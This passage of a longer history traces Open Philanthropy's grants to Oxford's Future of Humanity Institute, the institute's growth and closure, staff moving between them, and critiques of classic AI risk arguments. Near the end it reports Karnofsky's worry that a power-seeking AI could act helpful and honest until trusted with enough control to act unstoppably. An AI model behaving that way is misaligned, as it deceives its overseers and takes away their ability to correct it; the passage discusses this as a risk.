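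The scholars used their freedom in very different ways. In early 2020 Jan Kulveit advised on the Czech response to Covid-19 and, with several colleagues, launched a website that forecast the epidemic's course. According to Sandberg, it reached 10,000 users a day and supplied tailored analysis to officials in several governments. Carina Prunkl spoke to the Mexican Senate about the ethics of AI. Another scholar helped to launch a school in applied category theory, a branch of mathematics with no obvious connection to preventing catastrophes.

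In 2017 Open Philanthropy had worried that FHI's junior researchers lacked guidance. The scholars' record is mixed evidence on that point. They plainly had initiative, and the forecasting site was useful in a situation nobody could have planned for. But the variety of their work suggests that nobody was steering them towards a common set of problems.

FHI also began paying for doctoral students in 2018, in subjects including law, engineering, computer science, clinical medicine and zoology. FHI belonged to the Faculty of Philosophy, and Sandberg writes that it could hardly ever hire senior people from other disciplines. Students could work with FHI while taking their degrees in other departments, so the scholarships gave it some of the expertise it could not get through appointments.

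### The governance group

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, joined FHI in 2017 to set up its Governance of AI Program, later known as GovAI. The program studied how governments, companies and other institutions should handle advanced AI, and became FHI's largest team.

The 2018 award did not pay for all the work the group is known for. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a widely read report on how criminals and hostile states might use AI, grew out of a 2017 workshop and appeared in February 2018, five months before the award. GovAI also had other funders, and in its 2019 annual report it thanked the Future of Life Institute, the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative and "especially" Open Philanthropy.

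By early 2020 the larger group was producing a lot of work. That February, FHI's researchers presented five papers at a conference on AI, ethics and society in New York, including one by Prunkl and a colleague from Cambridge. Toby Shevlane and Dafoe asked whether publishing AI research helps people who want to misuse the technology more than those who defend against them. Others wrote about American public opinion on AI and what would change if AI systems needed less data to learn.

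The best known of the five, *The Windfall Clause*, proposed that AI companies sign a binding promise to give away a large part of their profits if those profits ever reach a historically unprecedented level. A company that considers such profits unlikely gives up little by signing. For example, if it sees a 1 in 10,000 chance of paying out $10 billion, the expected cost is $1 million. But a company with profits on that scale would have a very strong reason to escape the contract, and the means to try.

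GovAI left Oxford in 2021 and became an independent organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI. Sandberg says it left to escape the Faculty's bureaucratic restrictions. Much of what Open Philanthropy had paid to build outlived FHI because the people involved continued it elsewhere.

### Biosecurity before and during the pandemic

Piers Millett, whose post Open Philanthropy had paid for in 2016, co-wrote a 2019 paper on information hazards in biotechnology, which are true findings that could help someone do harm. The biosecurity researchers also worked on how to trace an engineered pathogen to the laboratory that made it. Gregory Lewis and David Manheim compiled a dataset of past cases in which human error or intent exposed people to dangerous pathogens.

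The group's work became more immediately useful during the pandemic. Early in 2020 it warned colleagues to prepare to work from home. Cassidy Nelson, one of the research scholars, set up a study of community testing for Covid-19 that began in Oxford. FHI reported that British and Czech leaders had asked its staff for advice "at the highest level of government".

FHI researchers also contributed to a *Science* paper by Jan Brauner and colleagues that estimated how well different government measures had slowed the disease. Sandberg calls it one of the ten most widely referenced papers in the journal's history. That is hard to believe if he means academic citations, since *Science* has published for well over a century and the paper was three years old when he wrote. He may have been counting mentions in the press and online.

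*Future Proof* (2021), a report on how Britain could become more resilient to extreme risks, is a good example of what a bigger institute could do. Its authors included Toby Ord, a philosopher at FHI; Millett, Lewis and Nelson on biosecurity; and Jade Leung and Markus Anderljung on AI governance. They wrote it with people from Cambridge and from a policy organisation in London. A British minister mentioned it favourably in a speech.

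This makes the doubt about policy that Open Philanthropy expressed in 2017 look less serious, though most of the evidence comes from FHI's own reports. Nobody can know which papers FHI would not have produced without the grants. Ord, Bostrom and others were already at FHI before the large award. The grants most clearly affected the number of scholars, students and governance researchers, because FHI could not have offered so many posts on its old income.

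### The grants of 2020 and 2021

Open Philanthropy kept adding money after 2018, mostly for people at the start of their careers.

| Date | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | New doctoral posts | $939,263 |
| May 2020 | New research scholars (two grants) | $1,586,224 |
| 2021 | Early-career programmes, over two years | $3,121,861 |
| August 2021 | Survey of economists | $30,000 |
| November 2021 | Administration and operations | $400,000 |

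The first three rows make up 93% of the new money. Open Philanthropy was now using FHI largely to train people, and it classified several of these grants as building capacity in the field. This fits its belief that too few capable people worked on AI risk and related subjects. Most of the people the grants supported would leave FHI, since a scholar's post lasted two years.

Open Philanthropy made the smallest grant so that FHI could ask economists how likely world economic growth was to rise significantly. A change on the scale of the industrial revolution ought to show up in growth, among other places.

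Open Philanthropy made its last grant, for FHI's administration, through Effective Ventures Foundation UK, a charity that housed effective altruism projects. The other large grant of 2021 went through the University of Oxford. Neither side explained the choice, but FHI was by then having great difficulty with the university's administration, and an outside charity could pay for help without waiting for the Faculty of Philosophy to process each step.

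### A sum from pooled judgements

A committee, rather than the usual single investigator, handled the money for doctoral students and scholars. Open Philanthropy lists the Committee for Effective Altruism Support as the investigator for both the doctoral grant and the scholars' grants of May 2020, and says in each case that the committee's "aggregated judgments" set the final figure. Good Ventures gives the same explanation for the $3.1 million of 2021.

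The grant descriptions do not include the individual judgements or the method of combining them, and the method can greatly affect the amount. Suppose five members favour grants of $0.4 million, $0.6 million, $0.8 million, $1 million and $2.2 million. The average is $1 million and the median, the middle value, is $0.8 million. If the highest figure were $4.2 million instead, the average would rise to $1.4 million, but the median would not change.

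Pooling helps here because nobody could calculate what a doctoral student at FHI was worth, and the errors in several people's guesses partly cancel out if they think independently. It does not remove the errors that members tend to have in common when they share friends, reading and assumptions. It also makes the result harder to examine. When Beckstead investigated the 2017 grant, outsiders could read why FHI wanted £1 million for reserves and disagree with him. They cannot do this with a pooled figure, because no single person argued for it.

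### What the total includes

Open Philanthropy lists eight awards to FHI from 2016 to 2021, totaling $20,439,235. The 2018 award accounts for 60% of this. Another count from the same database puts the total at more than $20 million by July 2022. This does not independently confirm the first figure, but it does suggest that Open Philanthropy made no further large grants to FHI after 2021.

The list includes the 2018 award at the $12.25 million that Open Philanthropy committed, not at the ceiling of £13.43 million. Using the ceiling, at $1.30 to the pound, would give a total of about $25.6 million, of which about $5 million was never committed. The list also excludes whatever FHI received through the Future of Life Institute's 2015 competition. Any support for GovAI after it became independent counts as GovAI's funding, not FHI's, even though some of the same people were doing the same work.

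Open Philanthropy's grant categories greatly understate how much of the money went to AI. It placed only the 2017 general grant, just under a tenth of the total, under AI risk. It placed the 2018 award under global catastrophic risks, although GovAI was among its main uses. Nobody has published a more accurate breakdown.

FHI's spending is the hardest figure to establish. Sandberg writes that "a large part" of the 2018 grant remained unspent, because the Faculty had limited capacity to hire people and later stopped hiring. He is describing the £13.3 million that Oxford announced, so he may mean mainly the roughly £4 million that Open Philanthropy had not committed at its last update. If FHI also left some of the committed money unspent, the $20.4 million figure overstates what it used. Open Philanthropy did not lower its figure afterwards, but a funder can leave a commitment in its records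 after the recipient has stopped drawing on it.

### How far FHI depended on the money

The share of FHI's income that came from Open Philanthropy cannot be calculated exactly after 2017 because there are no published budgets, but staff numbers allow a rough estimate of FHI's annual costs in 2019. In 2014, twelve people cost about £700,000, or £58,000 each. At that rate, 40 people would have cost £2.3 million a year. At £75,000 each, to allow for higher prices and a larger office, they would have cost £3 million.

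Other funders must have paid part of this. The European Research Council gave €2 million for a project on decision-making under extreme uncertainty. Such grants can run for five years, so this one might have provided around £350,000 a year if it was still active in 2019. GovAI had its two other named funders. FHI also took part in the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which began in 2016 and involved several universities, but FHI's share of the centre's money is unclear. If all the other sources provided between £0.5 million and £1 million, Open Philanthropy was paying for between 55% and 85% of FHI's spending.

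| Year | Evidence | Open Philanthropy's share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Spending of about £1 million; one grant of £88,922, in September | under 9% |
| 2017 | Planned spending of £1.3 million; about £620,000 for new staff, probably over two or three years | perhaps 15–30% |
| 2018 | The large award began in July | rising, but no basis for a figure |
| 2019 | About 40 staff | roughly 55–85% |
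| 2020 | Two further awards, together about £2 million | probably similar to 2019 |
| 2021 | GovAI left; three more awards, together $3.55 million | no basis for a figure |
| 2022–2024 | No new awards in the funder's list; no permission to raise money | no basis for a figure, but possibly most of it |

The estimates for 2017 and 2019 rest on assumptions that could easily be wrong, but the change between those years is too large for errors in them to explain. Within about two years, Open Philanthropy went from contributing to FHI's budget to providing most of its funding.

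Spending is a better measure of FHI's dependence than income, as the 2017 grant shows. FHI received £1.62 million at once, more than it planned to spend that year, and most of it went into reserves. Those reserves made FHI less dependent on any funder's next decision, even though its income that year would have made it look heavily dependent.

Smaller donors could not have replaced Open Philanthropy. By July 2022 the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also supported work on existential risk, had given FHI nearly $250,000, about one eightieth as much as Open Philanthropy. Sandberg says ordinary people made a growing number of small gifts, which he valued as a sign of interest in the research, but he doesn't give a total.

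In its last years, FHI probably became more dependent on Open Philanthropy even as Open Philanthropy's support shrank. FHI could not look for new donors, so it had to live on the grants it already held, most of which came from Open Philanthropy. Yet it was in little danger of running out of money if Open Philanthropy lost interest. It had money it could not use, and it depended at least as much on the Faculty, because only the Faculty could give its researchers contracts.

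### Why the money could not save the institute

According to Sandberg, the Faculty of Philosophy froze FHI's hiring and fundraising starting in 2020. The freeze cannot have been complete at first, because early that year FHI welcomed new scholars, invited applications for a summer fellowship and began choosing doctoral students. Open Philanthropy also gave $3.1 million through the university in 2021. The Faculty may have allowed exceptions, or some of the money may have been agreed on before the freeze.

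Even before the freeze, it took FHI a long time to get access to approved money. Its administrators invented a joke unit of work, "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails, the number it took to get one small grant into FHI's account within the Faculty after the funder and the university had both approved it. At five minutes an email, that is almost 26 hours.

A larger grant was no remedy because an institute's hiring is limited both by its money and by how many hires its university will process. If FHI could afford to hire fifteen people in a year but the Faculty would process only five, another million pounds would add nobody. Under a full freeze, FHI could hire no one, however much money it had. Open Philanthropy warned in 2017 that extra funding might have diminishing returns, but its concern was the quality and supervision of new staff. It did not mention that FHI might be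 unable to hire them at all.

FHI's own employment policy made it especially vulnerable when it could not replace people who left. It gave people contracts of two or three years because the university made it almost impossible to dismiss anyone, and Sandberg estimates that about 30% received an extension. This was a sensible way to take risks on unusual candidates while FHI could still replace those who left, but without replacements, the institute shrank as contracts ended. If all 40 people had been on their first contracts and 30% had stayed on, only twelve would have remained after three years. The real number will have differed, since some had already been there for many years, but FHI did lose its lead researchers and, above all, its junior ones.

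FHI continued working with the people it had. Its researchers started a programme on the ethics of digital minds. In 2023 Patrick Butlin and colleagues published a long study of whether existing AI systems might be conscious, and the *New York Times* covered it. FHI had been unable to update its website since 2022.

In late 2023 the Faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining staff's contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. GovAI had shown that a group could survive by leaving, but FHI was part of the university and had no separate legal existence. The university held the grants that Open Philanthropy had made through it, so Bostrom could not simply have moved the money and staff elsewhere.

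### Whether growth caused the conflict

Sandberg describes FHI's last years as "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". The Decoder's *Nick Bostrom sparked a global AI debate* also attributes the closure to bureaucratic hurdles, but its only evidence is his report. Sandberg warns that he is not unbiased, and he does not give the Faculty's reasons for the freeze. The Philosophy Faculty had to answer for dozens of employees working on pandemics, AI policy and alien civilisations, and might give a very different account.

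One plausible explanation is that FHI grew too quickly on outside money. The freeze began within about two years of the largest donation in the Faculty's history. Each new employee added contracts, appointment panels and accounts to the work of the Faculty's administrators, whose numbers did not automatically rise with FHI's grants. The grants also favoured people whom philosophers were poorly placed to assess, such as biologists and policy researchers. Sandberg concedes that FHI kept its informal structure for too long as it expanded and "somewhat failed" to build a better one.

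But FHI's friction with Oxford began before the money arrived. In its first years, FHI already had to choose people whose work would make sense to the outside philosophers on its appointment panels. In a 2018 poem, Bostrom joked about Oxford's "thousand meetings, thousand emails, thousand rules", though he also thought that such a slow institution left room for odd projects to grow unnoticed. FHI was much harder to overlook once it had 40 people and the Faculty's largest donation.

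Not everyone at Oxford resented FHI's growth. When the Oxford Martin School announced the donation, its director, Charles Godfray, said he was delighted and called FHI "world-renowned". The School shared FHI's interest in interdisciplinary work but no longer funded the institute directly. The Faculty had more reason to see the donation as a burden because it had to handle the paperwork.

FHI's own behaviour is another explanation, as Sandberg acknowledges. The institute prided itself on ignoring credentials and university politics. It did not put enough effort into its relationship with the Faculty, and several times it made "serious missteps" because it misjudged how colleagues elsewhere in the university would take its messages. He does not say what the messages were. A tribute by Bostrom, which Sandberg reprints, suggests how this could happen. Bostrom praises FHI's administrators, one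 of whom he says worked 21 or 22 hours a day for weeks, and contrasts their calibre with that of "typical university administrators". Such remarks would not have helped relations with the university if people at FHI made them while they still needed those administrators' help.

The pandemic is a weaker explanation. It could explain a hiring pause in 2020, when the university's finances were uncertain, but it hardly explains a fundraising ban, and it doesn't explain restrictions that lasted until 2024.

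The timing also suggests that growth does not fully explain the closure. FHI was shrinking after 2021, because its largest team had left and it could not replace the others who went. If the volume of work had been the Faculty's main problem, that problem should have eased, yet the Faculty still closed the institute. By then the cause was more likely a breakdown in trust, or a judgement that FHI did not belong in a philosophy faculty, than the number of contracts.

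Growth probably made FHI's old incompatibility with the Faculty harder for either side to tolerate, and FHI's neglect of university politics left it with few allies when it needed them. Open Philanthropy could have paid for more administrators earlier, or made part of the 2018 award conditional on the Faculty's agreement to a hiring plan, though neither would necessarily have worked. Sandberg concludes that long-term funding with few restrictions on subject is worth more than a very large sum. A smaller grant over ten years would have placed fewer demands on the Faculty at any one time, but it would not have made the Faculty want the institute.

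## How funder and institute influenced each other, 2014–2026

At least seven people who had worked at FHI went on to work for Open Philanthropy, all of them before the institute closed.

| Person | Work at FHI | Work for the funder | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nick Beckstead | Research fellow | Contractor, then program officer | 2014 |
| Daniel Dewey | Research fellow | Contractor on AI risk | 2015 |
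| Joseph Carlsmith | Research assistant | Research on long-term risks | September 2018 |
| Andrew Snyder-Beattie | Project manager, then Director of Research | Biosecurity grants | April 2019 |
| Damon Binder | Research scholar | Research on pandemics and biotechnology | September 2022 |
| Lukas Finnveden | Research scholar | Research on AI risk | September 2022 |
| Max Daniel | Research and project management | Grants to build capacity in the field | November 2022 |

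Hardly anyone moved the other way, from Open Philanthropy to FHI. Beckstead had apparently worked for GiveWell before he joined FHI, but no Open Philanthropy staff appear to have left for the institute. FHI's short contracts may partly explain the imbalance, since they gave its researchers a reason to look for other work.

### The people who moved

Beckstead had the most say over FHI's money. He investigated the general grant of 2017 and the large award of 2018, according to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — Work on Global Catastrophic Risks*. He had also set up the funder's programmes in scientific research and effective altruism. By 2020 he oversaw a substantial part of its research and grants on catastrophic risks, according to the introduction to *Nick Beckstead fireside chat 2020*.

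The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Nick Beckstead* page lists him as a board member of Effective Ventures and chair of the Centre's American board while he worked for Open Philanthropy. Effective Ventures, a charity, later passed on Open Philanthropy's last grant to FHI, in November 2021. Beckstead left Open Philanthropy that month to run the FTX Foundation, the charity of a cryptocurrency exchange, and resigned a year later when the exchange collapsed, according to the EA Forum's *Nick Beckstead*. It is not clear whether he had any part in the grant to FHI.

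Snyder-Beattie's move is in some ways more striking. He spent five years at FHI, where his work included recruitment and fundraising (Levine, *New Staff in Communications, Grants, Operations, Programs, and Research*, 2020). He joined Open Philanthropy nine months after it made its largest award to the institute. Good Ventures also records a £20,000 gift to Oxford, partly for his own research costs, made shortly after he had been FHI's Director of Research. Nobody has published evidence that he negotiated the 2018 award or that anyone had discussed a job with him by then. But people who raise money from a foundation they might later work for have a reason to stay on good terms with it, whether or not they act on that reason.

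Binder and Finnveden had been in the Research Scholars Programme, which Open Philanthropy had largely funded. A funder that trains people for a field should be pleased when some are good enough to hire. The drawback is that these hires have learned what counts as a good question from people the funder already supports.

Few of Open Philanthropy's staff had worked at FHI: at least five out of more than 100 in late 2024. These FHI alumni mostly worked on catastrophic risks, where they made up a larger share of the staff. Two members of the AI governance team, Julian Hazell and Trevor Levin, had been summer fellows at GovAI, the group that left FHI in 2021.

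Carl Shulman is not on the 2024 staff list. His documented influence came from conversations like the one GiveWell published in 2013 and from Karnofsky's high opinion of his reasoning.

### What the funder disclosed

When Karnofsky argued for the AI programme in 2016, he presented these connections as an advantage. He thought it would be easy to do harm in this field, and that the best protection was to know the people who had thought about it most. Open Philanthropy's post gives Dewey as its example, because he had worked at FHI and the Future of Life Institute and had been a research associate at MIRI.

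In his September 2016 retrospective, Karnofsky discussed whether his social circle had changed his views and disclosed that he shared a house with Beckstead. He wrote that his other housemates, like him, sympathised with effective altruism but were not closely tied to it, and that he had little social contact with others in the community. According to Open Philanthropy, he did deal with many of them at work, partly because some of his employees identified with the movement.

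That disclosure was about Karnofsky's thinking rather than a particular grant. Six months later, Open Philanthropy (2017) published its case for the general grant to FHI and named Beckstead as the investigator. The surviving page does not mention that he used to work at FHI or that he lived with the head of the organisation recommending the grant.

Open Philanthropy used to include such relationships in its public write-ups of grants. In August 2017 it generally stopped and removed most of the old disclosures from its website, keeping a few that people had already discussed elsewhere or that were important to the case for a grant. Open Philanthropy's *Relationship Disclosure Policy* explains that some of the disclosures seemed to intrude unnecessarily on the privacy of staff and grantees. Investigators still had to disclose relationships to the people who approved their grants.

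The funder's main defence of making such grants, also set out in the policy, is that its investigators have deep experience in their fields and sometimes know the applicants, so a ban would rule out some of its best opportunities. This argument is reasonable for a field as small as AI risk was in 2015, when somebody who had never met anyone at FHI would probably have known too little about its work to judge it.

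Internal disclosure works best when the person told about a tie is more detached than the person who has it. Karnofsky already knew where Beckstead had worked and was himself close to Beckstead, so telling him about the connection would not have brought in an independent opinion. Outsiders could have provided one, but after August 2017 they had to piece the relationships together from staff biographies.

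*Make Conflict of Interest Policies Public*, a post on the effective altruism movement's forum, pointed out that the Hewlett, Carnegie and Gates foundations publish their conflict of interest policies. It described finding Open Philanthropy's policy on disclosing relationships but not its full rules on conflicts.

The funder now publishes a summary of its rules on conflicts of interest. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires each grant investigator to keep a list of relevant relationships and update it at least once a year. The list covers family, romantic partners, close friends, mentors, prior employers and sources of financial support. The legal team consults the leadership and recommends how to handle each conflict. The investigator may only have to tell the other approvers, or may have to withdraw or let an independent reviewer assess the grant.

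Under these rules Beckstead would have had to list FHI, and probably Karnofsky too if Karnofsky ever stood to gain from a grant. The summary does not specify which ties are serious enough for an investigator to withdraw. That depends partly on whether a reasonable alternative reviewer is available, so the rules are likely to be most lenient in small fields, where close ties are most common. Coefficient Giving also generally discourages staff from sitting on grantees' boards but allows it under certain conditions. It is unclear which of these rules applied in 2017 and 2018, so they are not evidence that Beckstead broke any.

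### What FHI gave the funder

Ideas shared by Open Philanthropy and FHI are weak evidence that one learned them from the other, especially when people at both had read the same books. Karnofsky and Beckstead are each on record as having used a survey from FHI in their work on AI for the funder, but neither relied on it heavily.

By 2019 the funder was doing its own research on questions that Bostrom had made prominent. Levine (2019) reported in *New Staff in Operations, Programs, and Research* that Carlsmith was studying how quickly the capabilities of the best AI systems were likely to improve, using evidence from growth economics, evolutionary biology and the history of AI. Tom Davidson joined in January 2020 to assess arguments that transformative AI might arrive fairly soon. Levine explained that Davidson's conclusions would help the funder decide how much money AI risk should get compared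 with other causes.

FHI may have influenced this research, since Bostrom had asked how fast a takeoff might be and Carlsmith had worked at FHI. But Open Philanthropy would probably have wanted the research anyway. Karnofsky had already made the arrival date of transformative AI central to his case in 2016, after discussions with people he had not met through FHI.

Another project was much closer to Bostrom's early work. Bastian Stern, a philosopher with two Oxford degrees, was investigating for the funder whether people could ever colonise other stars. He told Levine that the subject might seem far-fetched but had "some relevance" to the funder's work on the long-term future. Some experts he consulted were surprised to be asked about little-cited papers they had written in the late 1990s.

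Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* depends on whether people can ever leave the solar system. If they can't, the potential lives lost to extinction fall from the numbers he calculated for a galaxy supercluster to whatever one star can support, which is ten trillion times fewer on his figure of 10¹³ stars. Karnofsky had discounted the essay in 2014 as too speculative, but five years later his organisation was paying somebody to check one of the speculations. Stern did not mention Bostrom in the interview, and other writers had made similar arguments, so the connection remains an inference, though it is hard to think of another reason why a grantmaker would care about the question.

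### What the funder gave FHI

Influence in the other direction is easier to document, because the funder paid for specific posts. Open Philanthropy thought that FHI had a "key staffing need" in biosecurity and paid it to hire Piers Millett. FHI reported that he was leading its biosecurity work by the following spring. Biosecurity had been the funder's first choice among catastrophic risks since 2014, while FHI had treated it as one interest among many. The 2018 award then paid to keep and recruit more people in the field.

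Open Philanthropy's grant let FHI act on an interest it already had, rather than imposing the subject. Bostrom's definition of existential risk had always covered engineered diseases, and FHI presumably wanted to hire Millett. If another donor had cared as much about nanotechnology, FHI might well have built a group on that instead.

The funder's preference for technical skill probably had less effect. Open Philanthropy welcomed FHI's recruits with machine learning backgrounds in 2017, but they had joined before the general grant. Other influences could also explain why FHI hired them, including the success of deep learning and the institute's collaboration with DeepMind.

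Influence is harder to trace in AI governance. In May 2016 Karnofsky wrote that he wanted more institutions to work out how governments, companies and researchers should respond to transformative AI. He suggested they could start with nearer problems, such as the misuse of drones and surveillance. He also worried that people paid to think about misuse would have an incentive to attract as much attention to it as possible. FHI started its governance programme a year later and was soon studying the malicious use of AI.

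FHI was already moving towards policy work before Karnofsky published his list, having won money for a joint policy centre with Cambridge in 2015. Karnofsky also knew of Bostrom's strategic work and may have been asking for more of something he had seen at FHI. So although some of FHI's 2017 grant went to the governance programme, the institute may not simply have been supplying what its funder wanted.

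The same uncertainty applies to the training of young researchers. Karnofsky's plans for 2016 included "pipeline building", meaning fellowships and other programmes to increase the number of people who understood both AI research and its risks. FHI started the Research Scholars Programme in 2018, but it was also trying to solve its own recruiting problem, and not all the scholars worked on AI. Open Philanthropy determined how large the programme could be, but it is unclear who first thought of it.

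The grants changed how much FHI worked on each subject more than they changed its range of subjects. FHI kept studying subjects that the funder had not singled out, including digital minds and alien civilisations, and the 2018 award also supported its macrostrategy research.

### The complaint about a small circle

Karnofsky had worried in 2016 that the funder was in an echo chamber. But he also thought that one of the best things a philanthropist could do was to give open-ended support to people who deeply shared the philanthropist's values and help their communities grow, which could create an echo chamber. He cited *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement*, a history of how conservative lawyers and their donors in the United States built a network of institutions. He expected to find people who deeply shared his own values mainly among effective altruists.

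He had also changed his mind about whom to consult. Earlier he had tried to become more like people with obvious achievements, and had expected closer study to bring him nearer to conventional opinion, but it moved him further away. According to Open Philanthropy's retrospective, he now found that successful people were often too busy to think carefully about unusual subjects, and that general good judgement could not make up for this. He preferred to talk to people who had thought about a subject for a long time and shared his goals.

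This preference can mislead a funder even if everyone involved is honest and careful. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 AI researchers find the danger plausible when they first hear of it. Half of them then study it closely, but only 2% of the other 900 do, which makes 50 people who were sympathetic from the start and 18 who were not. Even if nobody changed their mind, nearly three quarters of those who had studied the subject would tell a funder it is serious, compared with a tenth of the whole field. This effect occurs whenever people choose to study what already worries them, though it does not show that their worries are mistaken.

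Carla Zoe Cremer of FHI and Luke Kemp of its Cambridge sister centre made a broader version of this complaint in *Democratising Risk* (2021). They argued that the study of existential risk relied too heavily on one approach, which combined utilitarian ethics, faith in technology and an overriding concern for the distant future. Most people do not hold these views, and they thought it wrong for the small, unrepresentative group that does to decide which risks matter for everybody. They wanted a wider range of methods and more democratic decision-making.

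In a post about the paper, they said that some colleagues who saw drafts had warned that publishing it might cost the two of them, and the institutions they worked for, money from effective altruist funders. This is good evidence that people in the field were afraid to offend donors. It is weaker evidence about the donors themselves, because the warnings don't show that Open Philanthropy would have withdrawn a grant. But even mistaken fear can narrow the range of views a field publishes. If researchers drop awkward papers, the funder never sees them and may sincerely believe that nobody disagrees.

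Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) reached a related conclusion from outside the field in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. They described the people who work on AI safety as a community held together by online forums, careers advice, forecasting and prize competitions as well as by research, and argued that these activities both attract new members and produce the claims that members accept as knowledge. FHI's scholarships and Open Philanthropy's field-building grants fit that description well. Many academic disciplines fit it too, since they train their own successors, award each other prizes and decide what counts as a good question, but unlike AI safety, most have more than one important funder.

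In 2025 Yudkowsky complained that the funder had expected advanced AI far too late, and he thought urgent warnings had too little influence on the field. Cremer and Kemp's complaint was nearly the opposite, that ideas like Bostrom's had too much influence. They cannot both be right about which way the funder erred, but if a single organisation pays for much of a field, a mistake in either direction will affect most of the people in it.

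A funder could address this by giving some money to people who reject its assumptions, or by letting several independent donors choose grantees. Adding reviewers who share those assumptions is not enough. Open Philanthropy made some effort to hear from sceptics in 2016, and it funded MIRI despite doubting its research. This suggests that it could tolerate disagreement about methods, but it is weaker evidence of how it would have treated a grantee who thought the whole cause was a mistake.

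### Ben Garfinkel's criticism of *Superintelligence*

Ben Garfinkel's public comments are a partial test of whether FHI's researchers could criticise the ideas that had helped to attract its funding. Garfinkel, a research fellow in FHI's governance group, gave a talk in 2018 called "How sure are we about this AI stuff?" About a year later he recorded a long interview with 80,000 Hours, which gives careers advice to effective altruists. The interviewer, Howie Lempel, had earlier run Open Philanthropy's work on catastrophic risks.

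*Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020) reports that Garfinkel thought the classic arguments for AI risk had received too little scrutiny given how much money and how many careers depended on them. He had once found the arguments convincing but came to doubt particular steps in Bostrom's case.

Garfinkel first questioned the idea that a single machine would leap ahead of everything else. AI systems had been taking over one task after another, and he expected this to continue. By the time any system could do everything a person can, others would already be far better than people at most things. Engineers would then probably see small failures before large ones. He did not think this would guarantee safety. Governments have had decades of warning about climate change and still do too little, but they are better prepared than if the climate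 had changed overnight.

He was also unconvinced that giving a machine the right goals must be hard just because people cannot state their preferences precisely. Machines learn to recognise faces from examples, even though nobody can write down exact rules for doing so. This is a good reply to stories in which a machine takes a badly worded instruction literally. It is less effective against Open Philanthropy's version of the worry, in which an agent understands everything correctly but pursues a flawed goal, because a system can learn to predict what people want without being trained to act on it.

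Garfinkel's third doubt was about instrumental convergence, Bostrom's reason for expecting machines to seek power. He objected to predicting a technology by counting the possible designs. His example was an aeroplane with ten windows, each of which can be open or closed. At least one window is open in 1,023 of the 1,024 possible combinations, but nobody expects to board an aeroplane with an open window, because engineers do not choose combinations at random.

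The analogy shows that counting possible goals is of little use without some account of how developers choose among them, but it does not show that they will choose well. Aircraft engineers can see whether a window is closed, whereas AI developers may be unable to see what goal a trained system has. Garfinkel himself concluded that people should examine the process that produces a system and ask whether it tends to favour harmless ones.

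He also doubted how much anybody can do in advance. Like Karnofsky, he compared AI to the agricultural and industrial revolutions, but he drew a sceptical conclusion. As a reader summarised it in the discussion that followed, someone living long before either revolution could hardly have influenced how it turned out, so donors might have little influence over AI. The reader replied that this depends on speed, since anyone who shaped the first system to overtake the world would matter enormously. Karnofsky's argument required AI to be as important as the industrial revolution but easier to influence beforehand.

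### What his criticism shows about the field

In the online discussion *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, Garfinkel wrote that he no longer found the central argument of *Superintelligence* very compelling. He was then working at Bostrom's institute, FHI, in a programme that Open Philanthropy helped to fund. At FHI in 2019, Eric Drexler had published his own objections to the standard picture of superintelligence. Both facts are hard to reconcile with the idea that FHI's researchers simply repeated what their director and main funder believed.

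But Garfinkel's criticism did not threaten anyone's budget. He still thought AI safety and governance were among the best things to work on, mainly because they were neglected and there were several plausible ways to help. Cremer and Kemp's paper was a harsher test, since they objected to how the field was run, and they were the ones who reported warnings about money. The two cases are compatible if researchers felt free to dispute the arguments for the cause but less free to attack the people who led and financed it.

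Garfinkel agreed with part of the complaint about a small circle. He recalled that a few years earlier, many effective altruists concerned with the long-term future had felt that AI risk was very high, that advanced AI would probably come soon and suddenly, and that all existing criticism was weak. Opinion had since become more moderate, although little new evidence had appeared. Arguments for gradual progress could have been published more than a decade earlier, and some were. He thought people had deferred too much to each other and should have put more effort into criticism in the first years after *Superintelligence*.

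Karnofsky had changed his mind partly because the published criticism was weak. According to Lempel and colleagues, very few sceptical experts had ever gone through the arguments point by point. If so, the lack of a good rebuttal by 2015 was to be expected. Open Philanthropy's caution about Bostrom's scenario partly protected it from treating that lack as evidence for the arguments.

Others in the discussion remembered the period differently. One commenter, who seems to have known FHI from the inside, said there was an "arguably extreme spread of views" within the institute alone. But the same person had shared an office for months with people whose opinions seemed badly wrong, and had never talked to them about it. A group can gain little from its disagreements if its members rarely argue. The commenter also recalled people interpreting cryptic, second-hand remarks by supposed authorities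 when an online course in machine learning would have taught them more.

Garfinkel said that so little money had gone to AI risk in 2017 that the funding might have been about right even if many people were overconfident. He added that everyone should still be nervous about a community that had reached good decisions through badly calibrated beliefs. A funder that decides well in this way has been lucky, and has no reason to expect the same luck with its next cause.

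### The funder after Karnofsky

Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy in April 2024 and joined Anthropic in 2025. According to 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, his wife was the company's president and a co-founder, which gave him a large financial stake in it, and nobody would have seen him as independent wherever he worked. Dario Amodei, his long-standing adviser on AI, was another co-founder. The circle that had connected Open Philanthropy to the Future of Humanity Institute now also included one of the leading AI companies.

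In the interview, Karnofsky discussed 39 projects he wanted people to take on, such as training deceptive AI models so that researchers could learn how to detect deception. He no longer thought it was too early for useful safety research. He thought the work had become practical and that researchers could tell whether they had solved a problem.

He still wanted government rules, and he rated humanity's handling of AI close to zero out of ten. But he thought too many companies were racing because they wanted to, not just because they could not agree to slow down, so progress would slow only slightly if every worried person left the industry. This is a serious argument for working at such a company, but it also suits his financial interests.

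One of Karnofsky's worries in 2025 closely resembled Bostrom's treacherous turn. Karnofsky suggested that the best strategy for an AI that wanted power might be to do nothing suspicious. It would be helpful and honest, people would put it in charge of more and more, and by the time it acted nobody could stop it. He did not credit Bostrom in that passage, and the idea was already common in the field. He may have absorbed it from *Superintelligence*, from MIRI or from colleagues who had read both.

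By late 2024 Alexander Berger, who had ranked AI third among catastrophic risks ten years earlier, was leading Open Philanthropy. Luke Muehlhauser, the former director of MIRI, ran its grants for AI governance, and Ajeya Cotra, who had joined as a research analyst in 2016, ran those for technical research. Neither had come from FHI. Lempel had returned as interim head of all the work on catastrophic risks.

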